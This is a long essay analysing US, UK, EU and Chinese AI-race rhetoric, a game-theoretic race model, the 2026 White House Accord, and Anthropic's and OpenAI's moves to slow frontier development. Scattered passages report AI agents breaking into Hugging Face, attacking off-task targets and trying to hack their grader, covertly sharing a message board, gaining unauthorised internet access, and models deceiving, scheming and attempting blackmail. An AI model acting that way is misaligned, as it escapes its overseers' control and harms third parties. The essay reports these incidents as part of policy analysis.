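In 2023 Altman told senators that "there will be an impact on jobs" and that he was "very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future will be" (CNN, 2023). He did not say how many jobs would be lost, or when. His optimism was conditional, since he thought dealing with the impact would take "mostly action by government". He called government regulation "critical to mitigate the risks" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures*, 2023). GeekWire reported that he wanted oversight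 to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own.

Two years later, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" for American leadership if companies needed government approval before releasing powerful models. A licence that the government can withdraw is a form of approval, so he was now warning against something close to what he had proposed. His expectations of AI had, if anything, risen in the meantime.

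Altman could reasonably say that the evidence about China had changed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests. An American licence would not bind DeepSeek, and a delay of some months matters more when the lead is only some months long. Even in 2023 Altman had warned senators that a badly run agency could slow American companies enough for China to overtake them, so he may have given the same worry more weight. But a smaller lead doesn't make powerful models any safer, and it is at least as much a reason to coordinate with China as to drop licences. Altman had also talked about "global coordination" in 2023, according to Tech Brew (2023). By September 2026 he was calling for slower development.

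The questions had changed too. Altman's 2023 Senate hearing was called *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence*. His 2025 hearing was called *Winning the AI Race*, and Clark's was *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. In September 2025 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the administration's strategy called *AI've Got a Plan*. These titles are an imperfect measure of how opinion moved, because different committees chose them and control of the Senate passed from Democrats to Republicans in between. But witnesses at a hearing about winning the AI race will mostly get questions on that subject.

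Amodei's requests changed much less. In July 2023 he asked senators for tighter control of the chip supply and a testing regime for new models. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he called for "mandatory safety testing" and tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). He argued that chips and distillation were both helping China develop powerful models that anyone can download. He did not support banning such models outright.

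Amodei's forecast about biological weapons had a deadline of roughly July 2026, and Anthropic's own laboratory trial was too ambiguous to show whether he was right. He had predicted a "substantial risk" rather than an attack, so the absence of an attack doesn't refute him. He had asked Congress to fund testing of whether the risk was substantial.

Clark's forecast is easier to assess. "Transformative" has no agreed definition, but 17 months after he testified, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Clark also told the committee that the United States had to both win the race and get safety right. This separates two goals that other speakers tend to merge, but it doesn't settle what a lab should do when it can achieve only one of them.

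### Whether "winning" is a forecast or a goal

The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with a passage in which President Trump calls it a "national security imperative" to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This is clearly a goal, but the plan also makes forecasts about what winning would bring. The introduction predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and that an American victory will begin a golden age of human flourishing.

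Readers who share the goal might doubt those forecasts. The European Union has never had the world's largest internet companies, yet its 2016 data protection law has influenced privacy rules on several continents. A golden age would also depend on who gets the money, and that depends on tax, wages and public spending. A country could lead in AI for decades without improving any of these.

It is also unclear how anyone would know the race was over. The plan's introduction compares it with the space race, which ended, for most purposes, when American astronauts walked on the Moon, but dominance that a country has to "maintain" has no such end point. If winning means having the most investment, the United States had more or less won by 2024, when its private investment in AI was $109 billion against China's $9 billion, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. If it means having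 much better models, the same report shows the American lead shrinking, with the gap between the best American and best Chinese models on one public leaderboard falling from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. If it means being first to superintelligence, nobody had won.

The administration has been inconsistent about whether dominance is something the country has or something it wants. In a January 2025 order, the goal was to "sustain and enhance" America's dominance in AI. In the Action Plan six months later, the goal was to achieve it. In a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump wrote that American leadership in AI "will promote" security and "dominance across many domains". In a June 2026 order (Federal Register, 2026), he referred to "our global AI dominance" as something the country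 already had. Such inconsistency is common and harmless in speeches, but it matters in strategy because a country that is ahead can take precautions that a country struggling to catch up might not be able to take.

The December order also used this language to justify a policy. In it, Trump argued that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win, and he directed officials to challenge state AI laws that got in the way. The argument depends on a forecast that state laws would slow American labs enough to affect the outcome, but the order contains no estimate of this. A law requiring employers to tell job applicants that software is screening them, for instance, would hardly change who trains the best model, though some other state laws might well slow a lab down. "We must win" applies equally to every law, so it doesn't help identify which ones matter. Perhaps the administration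 would have opposed these laws anyway and found the race a convenient reason.

### British, European and Chinese versions

The UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the investor Matt Clifford and published in January 2025, made 50 proposals, including a twentyfold increase in the state's AI computing capacity by 2030. Clifford defended the spending as an asymmetric bet. If AI progress slowed, he argued, Britain would still gain from using existing AI and would have good computers and more trained scientists. If progress continued at its recent rate, Britain would fall behind without the investment. This argument is much better than the American one because Clifford says what would happen under each forecast, so a reader can support the plan without knowing which is right. It does assume that the money would not be better spent elsewhere, such as on hospitals.

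The prime minister, Keir Starmer, was less careful. Announcing the plan, he said that Britain had to act to "win the global race" and that the plan "will make Britain the world leader". Nothing in the 50 recommendations supports that forecast, and Britain was competing with countries that spend many times as much. People who heard only the announcement would have come away with a prediction that is not in the plan.

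European leaders also talk about a race. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, rejected the claim that Europe had already lost it and said that global leadership was "still up for grabs". She disputed that the outcome was inevitable but still assumed that somebody would win.

China's government has set goals both for leading the world in AI and for using it widely. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. American officials can fairly cite that as a goal of leadership with a deadline. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI, with targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A month earlier, Premier Li Qiang had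 proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

China's cooperative language deserves the same suspicion as America's competitive language, because each country has a lot to gain from the rules it favours. Rules that spread access to advanced chips would help a country that has fewer of them and weaken the position of a country that is ahead. The United Nations is less of a competitor. At a UN session described in a Brookings analysis of the 2026 AI summits, Secretary-General António Guterres called for global governance that would shape AI for the good of humanity, without treating any country as the rightful winner. He also proposed that all AI data centres should run on renewable energy by 2030, which was a value judgement and a request that he had no means of carrying out.

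### The White House Accord and the new name for AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The text, which Trump published on his social network, sets out "four layers of controls and auditing". Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including whether they "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team should check that "all of the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended". An outside auditor should assess the controls independently, and a committee of the company's board should oversee all of this and make sure problems get fixed.

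The accord has some merit as a plan. Unlike several of the labs' own safety frameworks, its four layers contain no forecast about China and no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. But the signatories set no deadline for putting the layers in place and no standard for an auditor to apply. News reports disagreed on how firm the accord was. Mascellino wrote that the companies had committed to the measures, while The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that the accord "asked" and "urged" companies to adopt them.

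The signatories also wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but they did not say what would have to happen first. A useful statement would name a condition that outsiders could check, such as a second serious break-in by a model after the audits had begun.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution". David Sacks, one of his advisers, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei called it "a start". He also said at the White House that "we can win safely" if the companies got this right and cooperated with Trump and each other (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). This is a conditional forecast, but a weak one, because "can" is compatible with almost any probability. It also assumes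 that winning is the aim. Someone could agree that the United States can win safely and still ask what it would give up if safety and winning conflicted.

On the same day, Trump signed an order called *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Trump also asked Congress to put the new term into law, according to Basu.

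Under the order, even a federal agency's spam filter counts as super intelligence, which is far from what most people in the field mean by the term. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, had to tell readers that the accord's title refers to AI in general.

The order's definition of superintelligence covers existing technology such as voice recognition, so under that definition the forecast "Superintelligence will arrive by 2030" can no longer be wrong. The order's title adds that the era of superintelligence has begun. The definition also distorts value judgements. Anyone who applies it to the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence will think the signatories want to ban voice recognition. If Congress adopts the term, it will need another word for what people are worried about. The order may cause little confusion in practice,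 since researchers and journalists are free to ignore it.

### Why a race can make AI more dangerous

The talk of a race matters mainly because a race might make companies less careful, as well as making them work harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of why this might happen.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

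Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/μ, and it gains *es* each time this turns a rival's win into its own. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by *x* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *es*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower *s*.

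If each team knows only its own skill, the winner's safety level is its skill divided by (*n* − 1)*e* + 1. If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leading team sets its safety level to its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. Safety is again capped at 1 in both cases.

The table applies these formulas with *e* = 1 and μ = 4, so differences in skill can matter up to four times as much as differences in caution.

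| What the teams know | Risk of disaster with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 20% |
| Their own skill | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's skill | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge makes things worse because a team that knows its lead is tiny will give up nearly all its precautions, while a team that doesn't know how close its rivals are will take the precautions that make sense on average. More teams don't always add to the danger. When the teams care little about who wins, the best of five is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, and it can devote more of that skill to safety.

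Language might affect enmity. With five teams that know everything, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 45 to about 27 percent, without any change in the technology. A government that persuades its labs that a Chinese success would be a catastrophe raises *e*. If a Chinese success really would be a catastrophe, the labs would be right to take more risk to prevent it. The model can't be used to judge whether it would be, but it does show that exaggerating the danger of losing increases the risk.

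The model simplifies the race by assuming that there is one prize and one winner, that a team can't lose its lead by having an accident, and that safety always slows a team down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed the last assumption at the White House when he said that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". If he were right, no lab would have a reason to skimp on safety, and the danger in the model would disappear. OpenAI's pause in training this autumn suggests that at least some precautions take time.

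The teams in the model learn how skilled their rivals are, but not how careful they are being, and they can't make agreements. The results therefore don't show that labs should know as little as possible about each other. A lab that could verify its rivals' safeguards would have less reason to drop its own. The accord's outside audits could help with that if companies shared the results, but the signatories agreed only that auditors would report to each company's own board.

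### Race talk without a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about a race is risky even if there isn't one. They worried that the rhetoric alone could encourage developers to skimp on safety and governance, and make it harder for countries to talk to each other. It could also start a real race, which would add the risk of conflict. If somebody won, very few people might hold a great deal of power. They suggested describing AI as a shared project with shared benefits instead. They acknowledged that there was real competition, noting that companies were fighting over a small pool of researchers and that China had announced its ambition to lead.

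Their argument is about what could happen, and they did not measure whether the language had changed anyone's behaviour. But the mechanism is familiar from Merton's example of the bank run. If each government says that the other is racing, each has better grounds for saying it the following year. According to The Decoder, lab staff described the result similarly in their July 2026 statement, which said that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone.

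The Cold War arms race was partly a mistake. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had only a small number of long-range missiles, far fewer than the United States. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force during the same decade.

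### How to tell whether there is a race

The reply to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh is that governments can notice a competitor without rhetoric. Data centres are big, chip purchases leave records, and anyone can download a Chinese model and test it. Chinese leaders have said publicly that they want China to lead in AI by 2030. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal, which is as unqualified a prediction as any by an American executive. On this view, "race" is an accurate description, and officials who avoided the word would be misleading the public.

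Underestimating a rival can also be dangerous. In 1948, American intelligence analysts thought the most probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Preparing for competition that never comes wastes some money and perhaps sacrifices some safety, but a government that plans for cooperation when its rivals don't cooperate may be unable to catch up, especially if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage.

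This is a strong argument for watching China closely and having the means to respond, but a weaker one for racing. Heavy investment in AI is consistent with several aims, including selling cloud services, automating factories and keeping up with the United States. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence, and thinks large new data centres are 90 percent likely if it is and 80 percent likely if it only wants the economic benefits. Seeing the data centres should raise the analyst's estimate from 50 percent to only 53 percent. A secret training project under military guard might be 40 percent likely in the first case and 5 percent likely in the second, so finding one would raise the estimate from 50 percent to 89 percent.

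The most useful evidence about aims is evidence that would differ between the two cases, such as how much of China's computing power goes to training ever larger models and how much to running existing ones, whether the state is pooling scarce chips in a single project, and whether officials have set targets for AGI or only for adoption. The AI Plus targets point towards adoption. Wu's speech points the other way, but he speaks for a company, not the state. The public evidence shows fairly clearly that American and Chinese labs are competing commercially, but it doesn't establish whether the Chinese government is racing for superintelligence.

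On capabilities, the length of the American lead matters less than the source of Chinese progress. If Chinese labs could keep improving at the same rate with their own chips and methods, the United States would soon lose its lead if it slowed down. If they rely heavily on distilling American models and on American-designed chips, as Amodei's July proposals imply, they would slow down too, so there is less reason to fear a pause. Researchers could test this by checking whether Chinese progress slows in the months when American labs release nothing new.

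Governments can also test a rival's aims by making an offer. If Washington proposed a limit on the largest training runs, with inspections on both sides, China would lose little by accepting if it mainly wanted AI adoption. It would be more likely to refuse or obstruct the inspectors if it were set on reaching superintelligence first. But it might also refuse for other reasons, such as distrust of foreign inspectors in its data centres, so a refusal alone would be weak evidence that it was racing. Acceptance followed by working inspections would be much stronger evidence that it was not.

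## The labs' change of position on slowing down, 2026

In January 2026, Amodei could not see how anyone would persuade authoritarian countries to stop developing AI, and he thought democracies could not slow down much on their own. In September, he asked the leading labs to slow down anyway and suggested that governments try to negotiate a limit on the pace of AI development with China. Because he explained his reasons publicly both times, his statements are useful for testing whether claims about feasibility are based on evidence or on the speaker's preferences.

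### Amodei's four essays

In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI or substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the method for building powerful AI was so simple that its creation was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor. In his view, if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democratic world held back, authoritarian countries would "simply keep going". He thought a "slight moderation" was possible if democracies denied autocracies advanced chips for a few years and used the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

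By June, Amodei wanted binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed that outside experts test large models for four kinds of danger, and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones, much as aviation regulators can ground an aeroplane. He did not ask anyone to develop AI more slowly. He wrote that stronger measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but that he didn't want to propose them before the evidence supported them.

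On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for labs to keep training models but take long enough to make them safe, and for outsiders to confirm that they had. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Part 2, published on 30 November, outlined legislation.

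| | What he thought possible | What he thought good | Evidence he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A slight moderation, if chip controls hold autocracies back. Not a stop or a substantial slowdown | More careful development, with democracies still ahead | A simple recipe, enormous economic and military value, no means of enforcement, politicians who rejected even mild measures |
| June | Binding American rules and a coalition of democracies | Compulsory tests and power to block releases | The hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and politicians more open to acting |
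| September | A slowdown no longer than the American lead over China, and perhaps some deals with China | An extra year or two for safety research and public debate | AI speeding up AI research, and the Hugging Face break-in |
| November | Legal speed limits and voluntary delays. Not a stop or a pause | Slower progress, AI's benefits, and democracies building it first | AI overtaking people "in domain after domain", and Anthropic's record of giving up revenue for safety |

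In January, Amodei considered slowing down nearly impossible. By November he recommended it, though he still considered stopping impossible. How far he changed his mind depends on how much slower he wants AI to go. Most people would consider an extra year more than a slight moderation, since it would cut the average pace by a third if dangerous models were otherwise two years away, and by half if they were one year away.

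However, Amodei believed that progress had sped up drastically over the summer. If the pace had doubled since January, halving it would only restore the January pace, which he had said at the time nobody could substantially reduce. On that reading, the two essays conflict much less than they appear to in the quotations.

The November essay is the hardest to interpret. Amodei gave three reasons for calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable": authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The benefits and the prospect of safety are reasons not to want a stop, but they don't make one harder to arrange. The point about authoritarian states bears on feasibility only if those states would keep building AI after others stopped, which is a separate forecast. He added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing safe AI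 was possible, "we would stop". So he thinks Anthropic can stop, and he must mean that getting everyone else to stop is infeasible.

He stated his position more clearly a week later. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. That makes "undesirable" a conditional judgement. He objects to the United States pausing alone, so someone who agreed with him could still work towards a pause that several countries joined.

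### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei gave two reasons in September for changing his mind. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He also said this process, called recursive self-improvement, could move faster than people's ability to understand and control what they were building.

Amodei's other reason was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. A swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that graded them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He gave no probability for this, but the period he was worried about runs from March to September 2027.

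The break-in also alarmed people outside the labs. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training, and that the company learned this only after the attack.

Outsiders have more trouble checking the claim about faster research. METR had unusually good access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable for a company that wants slower progress, but the redactions also suit Anthropic's commercial interests. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

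In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes METR's estimate that AI itself caused 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration over the past year. When a lab's researchers get more done, the lab has a strong reason to buy them more computing power, which also speeds up progress. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Doubling effective labour alone makes progress about 46 percent faster (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), but doubling computing power as well makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli puts AI's own share of the acceleration below half. If that is right, Amodei was wrong to say that AI doing AI research was the main cause, at least at his own company. A slowdown would also be easier to arrange, because chips are easier for a government to count than ideas.

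Amodei also explained that he hadn't wanted a pause before because he thinks the idea "made little sense" in 2023, when nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

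He has a point about laboratory work. A pause gives researchers more time with the models that exist when it begins, so six months in 2023 would have meant six more months with GPT-4. But institutions also need time, and they can prepare without a model that can hack. Negotiators could have worked on inspections, and engineers on ways to audit data centres, without any AI. In June Amodei himself complained that Congress can take several years to act, and worried that early government action was at least a year out of step with AI.

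The argument about 2023 also can't explain what he wrote in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described how developers had already seen models deceive, scheme and attempt blackmail, so researchers had plenty to study. He rejected a substantial slowdown because he thought it couldn't happen, with little regard to whether the extra time would be useful.

### The endorsements of 12 September

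Amodei published his September essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described how other lab leaders responded that day. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Musk had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", but said the details needed work.

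In January, Amodei predicted that if one company held back, others would build AI nearly as fast. Eight months later, the heads of three rivals endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. That is some evidence against the prediction, but endorsements are easy to make, and none of the three specified a pace. Musk also had a commercial link to Amodei, since Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

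According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators, and said it didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may be breaking antitrust law, which is why Amodei had said that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. Both can be right, since a company can delay its own model without consulting anyone, while a shared timetable might be illegal.

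That night David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, in effect dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (rules designed to suit the companies they regulate) or an election-season stunt. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that Sacks wanted to discipline AI through product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, rather than through an approval system.

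Sacks's dare to slow down alone is too crude a test of whether a company sincerely wants everyone to slow down. A company can want that and still refuse to go first, which would be the right choice if each company does best by doing what the others do. But the dare was useful because answering it meant separating what the companies could do on their own from what they needed others for.

### What the labs did

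OpenAI had already begun slowing down in August. After finding that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, it slowed the model's development and paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Both interruptions were short and followed problems with OpenAI's own models. They show that a leading lab can stop for a while and survive, so the general claim that "nobody can pause" is false. But they give little indication of what OpenAI would do if its models behaved well and the only concern was the overall pace of development.

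Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and it would use up about half of a three-month lead. The delay may set back Anthropic's progress by less than six weeks, since its researchers could use the time to prepare better methods for the next run.

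Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. The direct effect on speed is probably tiny. If a new model makes researchers 10 percent faster, they lose about 1.4 days of progress by going without it for 14 days. The wait is more valuable as a chance to examine a model before researchers use it to build its successor. Amodei described it as a small first step towards a speed limit.

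These actions are a partial answer to Sacks, since both companies accepted delays without waiting for a law. But the delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. It would take nearly nine six-week delays to add up to one year.

### Measuring a slower pace

A slowdown is hard to agree on if nobody can measure it. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, so better models have a lower loss. If a model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words, its perplexity is 8 and its loss is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.1.

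Pachocki proposed that each lab adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He likes loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system would have to address.

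Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later, so a lab could stay within an agreed limit and still make its models far better at hacking. But the proposal, like the if-then commitments in the labs' safety frameworks, does not depend on a forecast.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Dean and Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, proposes measuring computing power instead. Each company would log every task its chips perform and publish the totals. In the paper's example, a lab that isn't pacing itself uses 66 percent of its computing power to make AI more capable, while a lab that is pacing itself uses 20 percent for that and 51 percent to serve customers. The second lab could still earn a great deal of money, so a slowdown need not ruin the companies that join it. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not hold up against companies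 determined to cheat, but that extra audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to tell the two labs apart.

Some of this information is starting to appear. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company says it would expect these figures to change if the labs coordinated on the pace of development, so readers have at least some signs of coordination to look for.

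### Whether new evidence changed the forecast

Amodei's change of position has three plausible explanations. New evidence may have changed his forecast, he may have begun to want a slowdown and therefore judged the obstacles he listed in January to be smaller, or the labs' statements may have made coordination easier.

| Obstacle in January | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Other companies would build AI nearly as fast | Three rivals endorsed pacing, and OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some work. The labs were still discussing common limits |
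| Authoritarian countries would keep going | China's commerce ministry rejected the September plan. The White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents |
| Nobody could enforce a slowdown | Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and researchers proposed ways to audit computing power |
| American politicians rejected even mild measures | Members of Congress were calling for restrictions, and the labs had signed the White House Accord |

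The evidence improved on three of the four, so a more hopeful forecast about American labs was reasonable. Amodei had also written in January that there was a decent chance that "much more significant action" would eventually be warranted, but that this depended on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. The Hugging Face break-in was evidence of that kind, and he moved in the direction he had said he would.

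The faster pace of research is less convincing as new information, because he had forecast it. In January he wrote that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work, and that it might be only one to two years from building its successors on its own. Someone who already considers an event 80 percent likely should change few plans when it happens. Perhaps the faster pace came sooner than he had expected, or he had not fully planned for what he forecast.

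Both of his September reasons also concern danger, which is a reason to want a slowdown. Danger makes a slowdown more feasible only if other people see it too and become willing to act, as happened in the United States. In January, Amodei had treated politicians' unwillingness at the time as if it were nearly permanent. In March, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* allowed for such a change. It treated the feasibility and the desirability of restraint as separate questions, and warned against dismissing the possibility of extraordinary efforts, since political will "might change dramatically" once AI began to transform the world.

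### Whether a changed preference shrank the obstacle

Amodei became more hopeful about every obstacle at about the time he began to want a slowdown, which is suspicious. In January he saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop, but in September he listed several kinds of agreement they might accept. These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a limited deal is easier than a complete stop. But limited deals would have been just as possible in January, and he could have described them then.

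Critics suspected commercial motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a race for market share was dangerous and that nothing about AI's future was inevitable, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in first place has an interest in everyone keeping their current positions. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Politics may also have mattered. Days earlier, an Anthropic employee had resigned with a public warning, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that a voluntary slowdown might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

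Commercial interest could explain why leaders and followers all endorsed pacing, but it could equally have explained a refusal by any of them. Musk's and Altman's companies were behind, by Karpf's account, and a company that is behind gains when the leader waits. If Amodei had opposed a slowdown, critics could have said that he wanted Anthropic to stay ahead. Anthropic's six-week delay counts slightly against the commercial explanation, because the company lost time in a close race.

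An executive frightened by the Hugging Face break-in might, without any dishonesty, start to hope for a slowdown and then read every encouraging message as a sign that one was coming. In laboratory experiments, such wishful thinking influenced people's predictions much more than the odds they gave, so stating probabilities would help here. If Amodei had put the chance of a speed limit with China at 2 percent in January and 4 percent in September, readers would know that he had changed his mind mostly about what was worth trying. A move from 2 to 40 percent would need evidence about China that he hasn't produced.

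### Whether the announcements made coordination easier

In January Amodei called the belief that AI will inevitably destroy humanity false and "self-fulfilling". The belief that nobody can slow AI down can also be self-fulfilling. In Grace's game with two stable outcomes, a credible announcement by one player can be enough to move both from racing to holding back.

The events after 12 September fit this fairly well. Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators, and that afternoon Altman promised to do the same. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". In November Amodei described a smaller version of the mechanism. He wrote that when recruits told rival companies they had chosen Anthropic because of some responsible practice, those companies became much more interested in the practice.

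But the announcements can't fully explain the change, because some of it came first. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the government for tools to slow AI if necessary. OpenAI's August pause also came before Amodei's essay. The executives may have been responding to the same break-in and public alarm, and would perhaps have changed position within weeks of each other anyway.

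We can't know whether a similar essay in January would have had the same effect. Musk and Altman might have ignored it, since the Hugging Face incident had not yet happened. But Amodei's January forecast was partly about how people like them would respond to a proposal he had not made. Executives could test such forecasts with little effort by making a public offer with a date and seeing who accepts.

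Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less impressed by Anthropic's influence. The company tries to lead on capabilities so that it can lead on safety, and he argues that this pulls its rivals forward on both. He thinks Anthropic's safety standards are inadequate, so in his view getting everyone to match them does not make up for a faster race. His argument is about how good the coordination would be, so it can be right even if the announcements did make coordination easier.

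### The argument about China

Fear of China appears in all four essays, but Amodei used it to support different policies, so it can't by itself explain why his conclusion changed. In January it was a reason why nobody could slow down substantially. In June it was a reason to form a coalition of democracies and cut off China's supply of chips. In September it limited how far American labs could slow down, and in November it was a reason not to pause.

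Amodei's September version is the most exact. He wrote that companies in democracies can slow down only as far as the American lead over authoritarian countries allows. Suppose American labs are *L* months ahead and slow to a fraction *f* of full speed, while Chinese labs run at a fraction *c*. The lead disappears after *L*/(*c* − *f*) months. If American labs start eight months ahead and run at half speed while Chinese labs run at full speed, the lead lasts 16 months. In that time the American labs make eight months' worth of progress, so they gain eight months for safety work.

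| Chinese speed | How long an 8-month lead lasts at half speed | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
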